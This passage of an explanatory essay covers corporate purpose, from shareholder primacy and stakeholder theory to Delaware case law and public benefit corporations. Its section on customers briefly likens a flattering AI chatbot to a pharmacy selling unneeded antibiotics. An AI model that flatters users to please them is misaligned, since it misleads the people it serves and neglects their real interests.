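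Dodd hoped that business would become more like a profession, with standards higher than the law required. He thought shareholders who had never seen the factory were unlikely to develop such standards, so managers would have to. He quoted Owen Young, an executive at General Electric half a century before Welch, who felt responsible to the company's shareholders, employees and customers and to the general public. In 2019, the Business Roundtable promised to serve much the same groups.

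Dodd argued only that the law should allow managers to accept wider responsibilities, not that they would carry them out well. He admitted that less scrupulous competitors might undercut them, that serving groups with conflicting interests might be impossible, and that asking managers to do so might give them "dangerous powers".

Berle (1932) replied that Dodd was right in theory. The heads of a few hundred large companies were in effect governing American industry, but they did not act like responsible rulers and nobody could make them. Berle therefore refused to stop emphasizing duties to shareholders until someone offered "a clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else", because without one, managers would serve themselves. He also denied that he was defending a rich minority. He thought at least half the population depended on companies' shares and bonds,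 counting bondholders, savers, people with life insurance and all their families.

Berle and Dodd both expected companies to owe more to the rest of society one day. Berle wanted enforceable duties in place before managers gained more freedom, while Dodd was willing to let managers experiment first.

### Freeman's stakeholders

The philosopher R. Edward Freeman made "stakeholder" a standard term in management. In *Strategic Management* (1984), he defined a stakeholder as any person or group that can influence whether a company achieves its purpose, or that feels the effects when it does. His examples include employees, customers, suppliers, stockholders, banks, environmentalists and the government.

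The book opens with a manager named Bob Collingwood, whose next two weeks include a state hearing on plant closures, a visit from consumer groups, a demonstration against air pollution, a trip to see regulators and talks with a union. His sales have also fallen 15 percent. Freeman thought managers like Collingwood were struggling because they still pictured business as buying materials, making products and selling them. He thought they needed a deliberate strategy for each group that could help or hurt the company.

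Freeman was therefore offering advice on how to run a business more than a theory of what companies owe people. Twenty years later, *The Stakeholder Approach Revisited* (Freeman, 2004) summarized the argument as saying that, whatever a company's purpose, its managers must consider how they affect other people and how those people might affect the company, and must balance stakeholders' interests over time. Freeman rejects the idea that this sets shareholders against everyone else, because shareholders are stakeholders too and, he thinks, all the groups' interests have to move in roughly the same direction in the long run.

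Balancing interests over time is easier than satisfying everyone at once. A company could raise wages one year, cut prices the next and pay a larger dividend the year after. This approach works less well when a loss is permanent, because a town that loses its only factory may never be compensated. Freeman's summary also gives managers no rule for deciding how much one group should give up for another, which was Jensen's complaint.

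### Blair and Stout's neutral board

In *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law*, the legal scholars Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout (1999) gave an economic reason why no single group should control the board. They start from work that people can only do together. In a team developing a drug, one researcher might find the active ingredient, another work out how to purify it and a third test for side effects. All three are essential, so nobody can say how much of the final product each of them created.

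Suppose two researchers each give up $200,000 in other earnings to learn techniques useful only for this drug. The finished drug will bring in $1 million, so together they stand to gain $600,000. If they agree in advance to take half each, a week of extra work that adds $10,000 to the drug's value earns the person who does it only $5,000, so both have a reason to slack off. If they leave the split until later, they may waste much of the gain fighting over it.

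The researchers could also make one of themselves the owner. But once the other has spent $200,000 learning the technique, the owner can offer just $20,000 for it, and the researcher has to accept because the technique is worthless elsewhere. Anyone who foresees this will refuse to learn the technique, so the drug will not be developed. The researchers cannot prevent this with a detailed contract, because they cannot specify in advance who should do what in response to discoveries they have not yet made.

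Blair and Stout's solution, adapted from the economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, is to give control to an outsider. This person assigns the work, divides the proceeds and can dismiss team members, but gains little from favouring any of them. The researchers on the team give up power because doing so makes their colleagues willing to invest. Blair and Stout mention Chinese labourers who pulled boats upriver in teams and hired someone to whip anyone who slowed down.

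In a public company, the company itself owns the assets and the board acts as the outsider. The team includes shareholders, because the company has spent their money on specialized equipment, and employees, because they have learned skills that other employers may not need. It may also include lenders or a town that built roads and schools for a factory. Blair and Stout do not want employees or towns to control the board either, since that would only replace one owner with another. They call their solution second-best and accept that it may raise agency costs.

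Bratton (2021) judges the theory favourably in *Team Production Revisited*, but it is doubtful that boards are neutral when only shareholders elect them. Blair and Stout answered that scattered shareholders had little control in practice, and that their votes mostly offset the influence of managers. That answer is less persuasive now that large institutional investors hold so many shares. Even a neutral board may be unfair, because its job in Blair and Stout's account is to keep everyone content enough to stay, and people with little bargaining power may therefore get little.

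Blair and Stout do not list customers among a company's team members. Most customers invest nothing that depends on one company, so someone who dislikes a kettle can buy the next one elsewhere. But a hospital that has trained thousands of staff to use one company's software has made such an investment, which puts it in a position more like an employee's.

### Customers, other stakeholders and the public

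Freeman's definition covers almost everyone, but some people can protect themselves from a company much better than others. In the table, "the public" means neighbours and future people, whom a company affects but does not deal with.

| Group | Main protection | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Buying elsewhere | No good rival exists, switching is costly or the harm is hidden |
| Employees, suppliers and lenders | Contracts, and leaving | Their skills, equipment or money are tied to one company |
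| Neighbours | Laws, lawsuits and protest | The law is weak, and moving house is expensive |
| Future people | Whatever people alive today do for them | They cannot buy, bargain, sue or vote |

Even a selfish company has some reason to please its customers, because they can leave. A factory's neighbours can't avoid its smoke by taking their business elsewhere, but managers may still listen to them if they can protest or complain to a regulator. Freeman recalls that he originally told managers to worry about groups that could affect the company, and about groups the company could affect if those groups could "reciprocate". Future people fall within his definition of a stakeholder, but they cannot reciprocate, so his practical reason for considering them largely disappears.

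Putting customers first can harm the public. The paint factory that releases solvent into a river saves the cost of a filter, and a customer-first board might use the saving to sell cheaper paint. Many customers would be pleased, especially those who live far from the river.

What customers want can also differ from what is good for them. Someone with a cold may want to buy antibiotics, which do not work against cold viruses. The drugs can have unpleasant side effects, and unnecessary use helps resistant bacteria spread, which harms other people, including some not yet born. A pharmacy that sold antibiotics to anyone who asked might have very satisfied customers, and so might an AI chatbot that flatters its users. Martin's goal of customer satisfaction does not distinguish these cases from good service. But a company that tries to serve customers' real interests has to overrule some of their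 choices.

Customers also don't all want the same thing. In 2012, Amazon listed four sets of customers: consumers, sellers, enterprises and content creators. Consumers want low prices, while sellers would often prefer higher ones. A customer-first company may therefore have to weigh one group against another, which is the same problem Jensen found in the stakeholder view.

### Answerable to everyone or to no one

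The main objection to the stakeholder view is still Berle's worry that managers would answer to nobody, and Jensen's complaint about giving managers several goals strengthens it.

One reply is that directors already have wide discretion under shareholder primacy. Dodd noticed in 1932 that judges were increasingly willing to accept charitable gifts as good for the company's business. The stakeholder view also keeps the duty of loyalty, so theft is less of a danger than poor management by honest managers, whose failures become harder to show.

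Another reply is that stakeholders can hold managers to account themselves. Employees can resign, lenders can refuse new loans and customers can go to a rival. A manager who neglects all of them will soon have no business to run. These threats do constrain managers, but they protect employees with specialized skills and customers with no alternative supplier the least.

It does nothing for future people and little for neighbours. Both groups need someone else to act for them, such as a regulator, a court or a director with a specific duty to protect them. Berle suggested that shareholders might keep their right to whatever remains, but only after the law had given workers, customers and the community stronger claims of their own.

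Dodd answered that such laws take time. If managers may consider only shareholders, nobody inside a company may lawfully accept a responsibility to the public before a legislature imposes it. Suppose the paint factory's chemists discover that a new solvent is poisonous years before any regulator does. Until a law restricts the solvent, the people downstream depend on managers who are free to protect them but not required to.

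## The case for serving what shareholders want beyond money

Managers who spend money to protect people downstream may be doing what their shareholders want. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, agree with Friedman that a company should follow its owners' wishes, but argue that those wishes are not purely financial. People buy electric cars and free-range chicken partly to avoid harming others. Someone who would spend $100 to prevent $120 of pollution would presumably want a company they own to do the same. Hart and Zingales therefore argue that companies should maximize shareholder welfare, which depends on both the market value of the shares and the harms that shareholders suffer or object to.

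### When shareholders cannot undo the harm

Friedman would have companies make money and leave shareholders to spend it on whatever causes they like. Hart and Zingales agree with him about charity, because shareholders can donate their dividends themselves.

Pollution is often different. Suppose a company can earn an extra $10 million by dumping waste in a lake. The waste would do $40 million of harm to people who live nearby, and cleaning it up would cost $50 million.

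| What happens | Shareholders | People near the lake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company does not dump | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| It dumps and nobody cleans up | +$10m | −$40m | −$30m |
| It dumps and shareholders pay to clean up | −$40m | $0 | −$40m |

Shareholders who want a clean lake could have one by giving up $10 million of profit. If they take the profit and clean the lake themselves, they end up $40 million out of pocket. Once the waste is in the water, even a generous shareholder might leave it there, because removing it costs more than the harm it does.

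Friedman's separation of making money from pursuing ethical aims works only if shareholders can undo a harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. Suppose a company dumps waste in a lake. Even if cleaning the lake cost just $10 million, shareholders would have to organize the work, and each would prefer the others to pay. If the company doesn't dump the waste, every shareholder bears part of the cost of avoiding the harm.

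Some harms cannot be undone at any price. Hart and Zingales mention Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. Shareholders could donate their dividends to gun control campaigns, but it might work better if Walmart didn't sell the magazines. In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales (2022) add the example of Costco, which they say uses antibiotics in raising chickens. Its shareholders have no obvious way to offset the resistant bacteria that result.

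A company that maximizes shareholder welfare might still pollute the lake. Someone who owns 1 percent of the company would lose $100,000 if it did not pollute. In the 2017 model, this person also feels responsible for 1 percent of the harm, or $400,000. They would vote against polluting only if they cared about a dollar of harm to strangers more than a quarter as much as a dollar of their own. If most shareholders cared less than that, the company would pollute.

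### Amoral drift

A company may end up polluting even if most of its shareholders would vote against doing so. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift and use a takeover to explain it.

Say the company has 10 million shares, which are worth $10 each if it keeps the lake clean and $11 if it dumps waste in it. A bidder who cares only about money offers $10.60 for every share, whether or not other shareholders sell. The bidder also announces that if they get more than half the shares, they will force out the remaining shareholders at $10.30 a share.

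| A small shareholder's choice | If the bid fails | If the bid succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.60 in cash | $10.60 in cash |
| Keep the share | A share worth $10.00 | $10.30 in cash |

Selling pays better in both cases. A shareholder with 100 shares will almost certainly not decide whether the bid succeeds, so they feel hardly any responsibility for the lake when they sell. The other shareholders reason the same way. The bidder pays $106 million for a company that is worth $110 million once it starts dumping.

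A bidder who bought a polluting company to protect the lake would lose $10 million, because they would have to pay at least $11 a share and the shares would be worth $10 once the pollution stopped. Takeovers therefore tend to turn clean companies into polluters, but not the reverse. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review* that applies the theory to AI developers, notes that boards may also choose the dirty option themselves to deter takeovers.

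This argument assumes that people feel responsible only for outcomes their own decision could change. Hart and Zingales admit that shareholders would often refuse to sell if they followed Immanuel Kant's rule of acting only as they could want everyone to act.

U.S. law has also made this kind of takeover much harder. Delaware courts have made it difficult to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price. Many companies can use a "poison pill", which dilutes a hostile bidder's stake and in effect forces the bidder to win a shareholder vote first. Hart and Zingales think some drift remains because directors and fund managers believe, mistakenly in their view, that they have a duty to maximize financial value.

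Some evidence fits the theory. Hart and Zingales cite research by Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster, who found that privately held companies curb pollution more than publicly traded ones. The owners of a private company can more easily get it to do what they want, though public and private companies may differ in other ways too.

### Leaving or voting

People who object to what a company does can leave, by selling its shares or boycotting its products, or stay and try to change it. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice, and *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares how well they work.

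In the model, each company can prevent a harm of known size at a known cost. All investors own equal, tiny stakes in every company. They hold a binding vote, and each investor votes as if their vote will decide the result. Some investors care about other people, including the shareholders who would lose money. Under these assumptions, if most investors care about others even slightly, they will vote to prevent the harm whenever it exceeds the cost.

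This result depends on shareholders having small stakes. Suppose it would cost Costco $120 million to stop using antibiotics, and the benefit to public health would be $180 million. If three people each owned a third of the company, each would lose $40 million and everyone else together would gain a net $100 million. An owner would vote to stop only if they valued a dollar for someone else at more than 40 cents of their own money. With 100 equal owners, each would lose $1.2 million and everyone else would gain a net $61.2 million, so valuing that dollar at 2 cents would be enough.

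Broccardo and colleagues apply this reasoning to a real decision by the chemical company DuPont. In 1984, DuPont could have spent $19 million on incinerating PFOA, a toxic substance, but it released it into the Ohio River instead, causing an estimated $350 million in harm. Incineration would have cost a shareholder with a 20 percent stake $3.8 million, and someone with $500,000 spread across the whole American stock market 19 cents.

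Defenders of shareholder primacy usually welcome large shareholders, who have a good reason to stop managers from wasting money. But large shareholders also have good reason to resist spending that protects outsiders. Broccardo and colleagues say in *Exit vs. Voice* (2020), a summary of their research, that managers with stock options do too. Paying executives in shares may therefore reduce agency costs while making them less willing to prevent harm.

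Selling shares is less effective in the model because it lowers their price, which encourages less concerned investors to buy them. If 10 percent of investors sell their shares in polluting companies, fewer than 10 percent of those companies become clean. Selling also costs the seller future profits. If every company faced DuPont's choice, nobody would sell unless some investors cared about others roughly 4 percent as much as they cared about themselves. Selling can also do harm by pushing companies into clean-ups that cost more than the damage they prevent.

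However, if most investors are completely selfish, they will vote against any costly clean-up, and a committed minority may achieve more by selling their shares. A long campaign to sell shares can also change people's minds, an effect the model does not include.

The evidence Broccardo and colleagues cite is mixed. One study found that campaigns to sell shares during apartheid had no effect on the share prices of South African companies. Another counted 24 of 90 consumer boycotts as at least partly successful, but did not establish whether they had worked through lost sales or bad publicity. In the United States, the proportion of environmental and social proposals that won a majority of shareholder votes rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 20 percent in the first half of 2021. Most such votes are only advisory, though, so winning one has much less force than winning the binding vote in the model.

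### Investors who own the whole market

Even selfish investors may want a company to do less harm if they also own companies that suffer from it. In a hypothetical example from Condon's *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2021), BlackRock, a large investment manager, forces Chevron and Exxon to cut their emissions by 40 percent, and their share prices fall by 20 percent. BlackRock's holdings in the two oil companies would lose $6.3 billion, but Condon estimates that its whole portfolio would avoid $9.7 billion of climate damage. Condon acknowledges that this calculation is oversimplified.

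Eric Drexler, a researcher known for early work on nanotechnology, has given three examples of how a company's share value can rise while its shareholders lose. The company might poison a shareholder or the society they live in. It might make its customers, possibly including a shareholder, dependent on it and then exploit them. Or it might gain a little by destroying a competitor in which the shareholder also owns stock. Someone with $1,000 in each company would have $1,100 left if the first gained 10 percent and the second became worthless.

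The last example also shows a danger in serving investors who own shares in every company. If the first company won by selling a better product at a lower price, its customers benefited, but an investor who owned both companies might have preferred them not to compete. Hart and Zingales mention a study that found airline tickets were 3 to 7 percent more expensive because the airlines shared owners, although other researchers dispute that finding.

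Owning the whole market also gives investors no financial reason to care about harm that doesn't affect their portfolio. If the people around the lake own no shares and their losses do not affect other companies, a selfish investor will let the company pollute it. Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, argues that index funds, which hold shares across a whole market, bear only a fraction of the social cost of climate change. Index funds also have little influence over most carbon emitters, because these are private companies or have a controlling shareholder. Controlling shareholders are rarely diversified themselves. *Controlling Externalities* found that the wealth of those at large technology companies was far more concentrated than a diversified investor's.

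Votes by investment funds are a more direct test. *Do Universal Owners Vote to Curb Negative Corporate Externalities?* (2019) studied how 213 American fund families voted on more than 13,000 shareholder resolutions between 2013 and 2016. If owning the whole market made investors want companies to do less harm, the most diversified and patient families should have been especially likely to support resolutions about harm. They supported these resolutions less than otherwise similar families did. They may have had the incentive Condon describes and not acted on it. Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, also doubts that acting on it would make diversified investors better off.

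### Whose wishes count

Shareholders may disagree about what counts as harm. Hart and Zingales discuss the American distributor of an abortion pill. Some of its shareholders might want to make the pill as widely available as possible, while others might think selling it is sinful. A vote would produce a decision, but 51 percent of shareholders with a mild preference could outvote 49 percent with a very strong one. In 2017, Hart and Zingales conceded that if shareholders disagree enough, market value might be the best goal available.

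They reply to Friedman's comparison with taxation by arguing that no choice is neutral. A company that gives up profit to protect a lake burdens shareholders who care only about money, while one that pollutes the lake burdens shareholders who wanted it clean. This is a good answer to the claim that only social spending burdens unwilling shareholders. But financial value still has a practical advantage, because almost all shareholders want more of it and can see from the share price roughly whether they are getting it.

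Most people also don't vote their own shares. Hart and Zingales report that institutions held 16 percent of publicly traded American shares when Friedman wrote his essay and 60 percent by 2017. In 2022, they found that four of the five largest fund families had voting policies that promised to promote financial value. Funds could instead poll their investors or let them choose between voting policies. For example, one fund might support any climate proposal that costs up to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided, and another up to $200. Either approach would help only if investors took part.

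Votes also depend on wealth. In the model of exit and voice, every investor has an equal stake, but in a real company someone with 6,000 of the 10,000 shares can outvote 400 people with ten shares each. That majority owner would also pay 60 percent of the cost of preventing any harm, so the people with the most votes often have the strongest financial reason to let the harm continue.

Competition might also lead shareholders who care about the lake to vote to keep polluting it, if a dirtier rival would otherwise take their company's customers and do more damage. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is acceptable to do something bad because others would do it anyway, but they don't answer the question.

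People who own no shares still have no say. The families around the lake are safe only if enough shareholders care about them, and Broccardo and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to care more about their own community than about the rest of the world. Shareholders also have to know about a harm before they can vote to prevent it. Even those who cared about the families could not stop the paint factory from using a solvent that only its chemists knew was poisonous.

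## What the law requires of directors

Managers who want to protect people affected by their products need to know whether the law lets them spend the company's money to do so. Courts in Michigan and Australia considered similar questions in the 1910s, when shareholders complained that their companies kept profits instead of paying them out. The shareholders won in Michigan and lost in Australia, but differences between the two businesses explain much of the difference in outcome.

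### Ford's price cut

The Ford Motor Company started in 1903 with $100,000 of capital. By the summer of 1916, it was making about $60 million a year and held nearly $54 million in cash and bonds. It paid a regular dividend of $1.2 million a year and had also paid $41 million in special dividends between 1911 and 1915. Henry Ford, who owned 58 percent of the shares and controlled the board, then decided to stop the special dividends. He wanted to roughly double the factory, build a plant to smelt iron ore and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360.

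John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of Ford Motor Company, sued. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court estimated that the price cut would cost the company at least $48 million a year, because it could have sold more than 600,000 cars at the old price. Henry Ford had said publicly that he wanted "to employ still more men" and spread the benefits of his system. His testimony gave the judges the impression that he thought the company had made too much money and should share it with the public.

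A lower court had ordered a dividend of $19.3 million, which was half the company's cash minus the special dividends it had paid since the Dodges sued. It had also banned the smelting plant and any further expansion. The Supreme Court upheld the dividend but lifted both bans, and it did not interfere with the price cut. It said judges "are not business experts" and companies must often plan far ahead. Ford had opposed the dividend, but as the largest shareholder he was due about $11 million of it.

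The judgment is famous for its statement that companies are "organized and carried on primarily for the profit of the stockholders". The court said that directors may choose how to pursue that end but may not replace it with another. They could build a hospital for employees, but not adopt a general plan to benefit mankind at the shareholders' expense.

Lawyers disagree about whether this sentence was binding. The reasoning a court needs to decide a case binds lower courts, but later judges may ignore its other remarks, known as dicta. Rhee (2023) describes the sentence as gratuitous. The court could have ordered the dividend without it, because an older Michigan rule already allowed judges to intervene if directors abused their discretion by withholding profits the business did not need. Ford's plans would have cost about $24 million, leaving nearly $30 million in the bank. However, the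 court also used the sentence to answer Ford's lawyers, who had argued that the directors' motives were irrelevant, so it was more than a passing comment. Either way, a Michigan decision does not bind courts in Delaware.

Ford may also have been less generous than he sounded. According to Roe's *Dodge v. Ford* (2021), he had a highly profitable monopoly, needed cash for the new River Rouge plant and had raised wages partly to keep unions out. Admitting in court that he was pursuing monopoly profits would have hurt the company's reputation with workers and car buyers. Roe adds that the Dodges had sued to stop the expansion, so the final ruling gave them only part of what they wanted.

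### A meat company that never paid a dividend

The Sydney Meat-Preserving Company bought livestock, preserved the meat and exported most of it to Europe. Most of its shareholders were graziers, who raised the animals. When livestock was scarce, prices were too high for the company to make a profit, and when there was a glut, graziers had to sell for almost nothing. From the late 1870s, the graziers paid the company a levy of about 0.5 percent on their sales. In return, it kept buying when prices were high and paid fair prices in a glut. By the end of 1909, these contributions had reached £183,000, and the company had never paid a dividend.

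In *Miles v. The Sydney Meat-Preserving Company (Limited)* (1912), William Miles, a director and large shareholder, asked the courts to make the company aim at profits it could distribute to all its shareholders. The High Court of Australia ruled against him by two votes to one. Chief Justice Samuel Griffith reasoned that a duty to seek profits for distribution would have to be a duty to make as much profit as possible, and wrote that "no such contractual duty is known to the law". Under such a duty, a company set up to run transport to a new suburb would have to charge whatever fares brought in the most money at once, even if they discouraged people from moving there. Griffith added that the law did not require shareholders to run a company as a "soulless and bowelless thing".

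Supporters of the stakeholder view sometimes quote these words without mentioning the appeal. The Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal, upheld the result in December 1913 for a narrower reason. According to the High Court of Australia (1914), the judges found that the company had been trying to make profits for shareholders generally and might distribute them when it was prudent. They left open whether Miles would have won if the company had really sacrificed its other shareholders to the graziers. They also thought that parliament, in the act that created the company, clearly expected it to earn profits for its shareholders.

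The two cases are therefore easier to reconcile than Griffith's language suggests. Ford's company could pay a large dividend and still afford everything he planned. Without the levy, the meat company would have lost money over the years, and its directors feared that the graziers would stop contributing if it paid a dividend. In both cases, the judges left the running of the business to the people in charge.

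### Why directors usually win

Under the business judgment rule, courts rarely second-guess careful and honest directors who have no conflict of interest. This creates a gap between what the law tells directors to do and what it punishes them for. H2O's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, an online law textbook, calls these the standard of conduct and the standard of review. In Delaware, the standard of conduct is that directors must try "to promote the value of the corporation for the benefit of its stockholders". The standard of review is always more lenient, so directors can fall short of the standard of conduct without being held liable.

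Suppose the paint factory's directors spend $400,000 on a filter that no law requires, explaining that a cleaner river will help them recruit workers and avoid protests. A shareholder who sues will probably lose, even with good evidence that the filter will never pay for itself, because directors do not breach their duty merely by being wrong. The shareholder would have a much better case if the minutes showed that the directors expected no benefit to shareholders, even in the long run. Directors who want to be generous therefore have a reason to describe their spending as an investment. Ford argued in his written defence that lower prices were best for the company in the long run, but his testimony undermined that argument.

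One reason for the rule is that shareholders want directors to take some risks. Older company statutes gave managers broad discretion to try new products and abandon old ones, which raised the question of whether shareholders could sue for negligence when a decision went wrong (Hamermesh and Strine, 2017). If directors had to pay for every failed product themselves, they would launch very few.

In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a shareholder in Meta, the owner of Facebook, also failed to persuade a Delaware court to widen directors' duties. The shareholder argued that Meta's directors should protect diversified investors, who can lose if Meta makes money by harming other companies. The court noted that this duty would create a conflict of interest for directors with a large personal stake in one company, so judges might have to decide whether a business decision had harmed the whole economy.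 But it said that Delaware law allows founders to set up a company whose directors serve diversified investors.

### Craigslist and eBay

Directors have less discretion when they use their powers against a fellow shareholder. The classified advertising site craigslist had three shareholders: founder Craig Newmark, chief executive James Buckmaster, and the auction company eBay, which had bought 28.4 percent in 2004. After eBay launched a rival site in 2007, Newmark and Buckmaster, who controlled the board, took three measures to limit eBay's influence. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery examined each measure separately.

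| Measure | Effect on eBay | What the court asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered terms for directors | It could no longer elect a director alone | Does the business judgment rule protect the decision? | Upheld |
| Poison pill | It faced a penalty for buying more shares | Did the directors have a proper purpose and respond reasonably? | Cancelled |
| New shares for owners who gave craigslist the first right to buy their stock | Its stake fell to 24.9 percent after it declined | Was the deal entirely fair? | Cancelled |

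According to the full opinion, published by Delaware Courts, eBay needed at least 25 percent of the shares to be sure of filling one of the three board seats up for election. The share issue left it just short. The court applied its strictest test to the share issue because Newmark and Buckmaster had approved it as directors and received new shares as owners.

The two men defended the poison pill as a way to protect craigslist's culture of public service. Chancellor William Chandler replied that directors who choose a for-profit company must try to make it more valuable for all its shareholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that", he wrote (quoted in *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark*, 2017). The law firm Morris James (2010) concluded that people who want to run a company as a hobby should not take money from investors who don't share that aim.

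However, eBay had not asked the court to make craigslist charge for more of its advertisements. Newmark and Buckmaster still owned most of the shares and could keep running a largely free site, because the business judgment rule protects ordinary pricing decisions. Chandler therefore described a broader duty than he enforced.

### When the company is for sale

Directors have the least discretion when they sell control of a company. In 1985, the cosmetics company Revlon tried to stop a takeover by Pantry Pride and favoured a rival buyer, Forstmann Little. In *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc.* (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld an order blocking Revlon's defensive deals. It said the directors' role had changed from "defenders of the corporate bastion to auctioneers". Bainbridge, in *The Geography of Revlon-Land*, thinks this phrase has obscured some serious legal problems.

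Pillsbury's *Revlon in Review* (2016), a law firm's guide, lists three situations in which directors must take reasonable steps to get shareholders the best available price: when the company is up for sale, when its break-up has become inevitable, and when a deal will change who controls it.

For example, one buyer might offer $50 a share in cash, while another offers $48 and promises to keep a factory open. If both offers are equally likely to go through, the directors should take the $50. A year earlier, they could have kept the factory open by arguing that loyal workers would make the company more valuable in the long run. That argument no longer works because shareholders who sell for cash won't benefit from the company's later gains. The duty does not force a board to put the company up for sale.

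### Stout and Strine

Lynn Stout, who helped develop the theory that boards should be neutral, thought people read far too much into *Dodge*. Her article *Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford* questions the common belief that companies exist only to make money for shareholders. In *Dodge v. Ford and the Proper Purpose of a Corporation* (Stout and Macey 2008), a debate with another law professor, she argued that no modern jurisdiction requires directors to maximize shareholder wealth. Berger similarly writes that no statute imposes this duty, and quotes a former Delaware chancellor who recalled that lawyers paid "scant attention" to *Dodge* in the 1960s.

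Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, argued in *The Dangers of Denial* (2015) that Delaware law gives power only to stockholders. Employees and customers, for instance, cannot vote directors out or sue them for neglecting their interests. Strine (2024) "passionately" agrees with supporters of the stakeholder view about what the law ought to be, but not about what it is. He fears that claiming directors are already free to put others first will make the law harder to change.

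Miller (2023), in *Delaware Law Requires Directors to Manage the Corporation*, finds it absurd to deny that the Delaware Supreme Court has settled the question. Miller reads *Revlon* and an earlier takeover case, *Unocal*, as letting directors consider other groups only when doing so is consistent with their basic duty to stockholders. Bainbridge's *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (2022) replies to Stout and defends the Michigan decision as good law.

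Much of this dispute is about whether "the law" means what judges tell directors to aim for or what judges will punish. Henderson (2007), in *Everything Old is New Again*, calls shareholder wealth a standard of conduct rather than a legal mandate, and notes that the business judgment rule protects many decisions that depart from it. Delaware judges have repeatedly written that directors serve stockholders, which supports Strine and Miller on the aim. But Stout is right that shareholders can rarely enforce this aim against directors making ordinary business decisions. The two sides would disagree about the paint factory's filter mainly if the directors admitted that the filter would never benefit shareholders.

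### Permission to consider other people

Many American states have passed constituency statutes, which let directors consider employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. By 1991, 28 states had one, but Delaware did not. Most do not specify how much weight each group should get, though a few, including Pennsylvania's, make clear that shareholders' interests need not come first. The statutes generally permit directors to consider other groups but do not require it, so a worker who loses a job cannot sue the board for ignoring employees. Dodd wanted managers to have this kind of freedom, while Berle feared that they would use it to serve themselves.

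Delaware created a separate type of company, the public benefit corporation (PBC). The law took effect in August 2013, according to H2O's *Public Benefit Corporations*. Its main provisions are in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*.

| Section | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 362 | The charter must name at least one specific public benefit, which can be a good effect or a reduction in a bad one. |
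| 365(a) | Directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company materially affects, and the named benefit. |
| 365(b) | These provisions create no duty to the people who would benefit. Directors meet their duty to shareholders and the company if a decision is informed, disinterested and not one that no sensible person would approve. |
| 365(c) | If directors have no conflict of interest, failing to strike a balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter says so. |
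| 366 | The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the benefit and the interests of those it affects. |
| 367 | Only shareholders with a large enough holding may sue to enforce the balance. |

The law does not specify how much weight each of the three interests should get, so the board is left with Jensen's problem of exchange rates. Suppose the paint factory were a PBC with clean rivers as its named benefit. If its directors studied the damage to the fishery and still decided that $400,000 was too much for a filter, a court would probably accept their decision. A court would be less likely to accept it if they had never looked into the damage, because the decision would not be informed.

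The biennial report is also a weak check. It must include goals, standards for measuring progress and facts about the results, but the board chooses the goals and standards. The company does not have to publish the report or have an outsider review it unless its charter or bylaws say otherwise.

The creation of PBCs does not prove that directors of ordinary companies must put shareholders first, though some people argue that otherwise nobody would need the new form. Under Section 368, the PBC provisions do not affect the law for other companies, and founders might want directors to have a duty to consider the public even if the law already permitted them to do so.

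### Who can enforce the balance

The fishery cannot sue the paint factory for failing to balance its interests, even if the factory is a PBC. Only shareholders can, and they must together own at least 2 percent of the company or, if its shares trade on a national stock exchange, 2 percent or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. Shareholders of a private company worth $100 billion would need $2 billion of stock to sue, but only $2 million, or 0.002 percent of the shares, once the company was listed. OpenCasebook notes that Delaware sets no such minimum for shareholders who sue on behalf of an ordinary company.

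The statute does not specify a remedy if these shareholders win. Nothing in its text rules out damages, although the investment fund Variant says that it allows only an order to change course. Damages are still unlikely in most cases. A charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, and under section 365(c), failing to balance is normally not disloyal. Shareholders would therefore usually have to ask for an order that stops or reverses a decision.

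Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, suggests that Delaware's attorney general could also, in principle, sue a PBC that strayed from its purpose. But section 367 covers "any action" to enforce the balancing duty and allows only shareholders with a large enough stake to bring one, so it is unclear how an attorney general could rely on that duty. Attorneys general have firmer authority over nonprofits, such as the foundation that oversees OpenAI.

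Shareholders who dislike a company's mission can vote to drop its PBC status, which is simpler than going to court. Variant's *AI Governance* explains that this takes a simple majority, unless the company's charter requires more.

No court has yet enforced a PBC's mission, according to Variant. Shareholders have sued four listed PBCs, but never over the duty to balance. Latsonas wrote in August 2026 that Delaware's courts had still not defined what this duty requires. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came closest to testing whether an AI developer's mission is binding. The court dismissed the case without deciding that question after a jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late. Even a ruling in his favour might have had little bearing on PBCs, because Musk sued in 2024 over OpenAI's commitments as a nonprofit and its business became a PBC only in October 2025.

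## Should a company with large cash reserves pay dividends or reinvest?

Courts seldom order a company to pay a dividend, although the Michigan Supreme Court did in *Dodge v. Ford*, so directors usually decide what to do with spare cash. Whether shareholders gain from a dividend depends on what the company would otherwise have done with the money.

### When a dividend changes nothing

In *Dividend Policy, Growth, and the Valuation of Shares* (1961), the economists Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani showed that, under idealized conditions, dividends do not affect shareholders' wealth once a company has decided which projects to carry out.

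Suppose a company has 100 shares, a business worth $9,000 and $1,000 in cash, so each share is worth $100. If it pays a dividend of $10 a share, someone with ten shares will have $900 in shares and $100 in cash. Without the dividend, they could have the same amounts by selling one share for $100.

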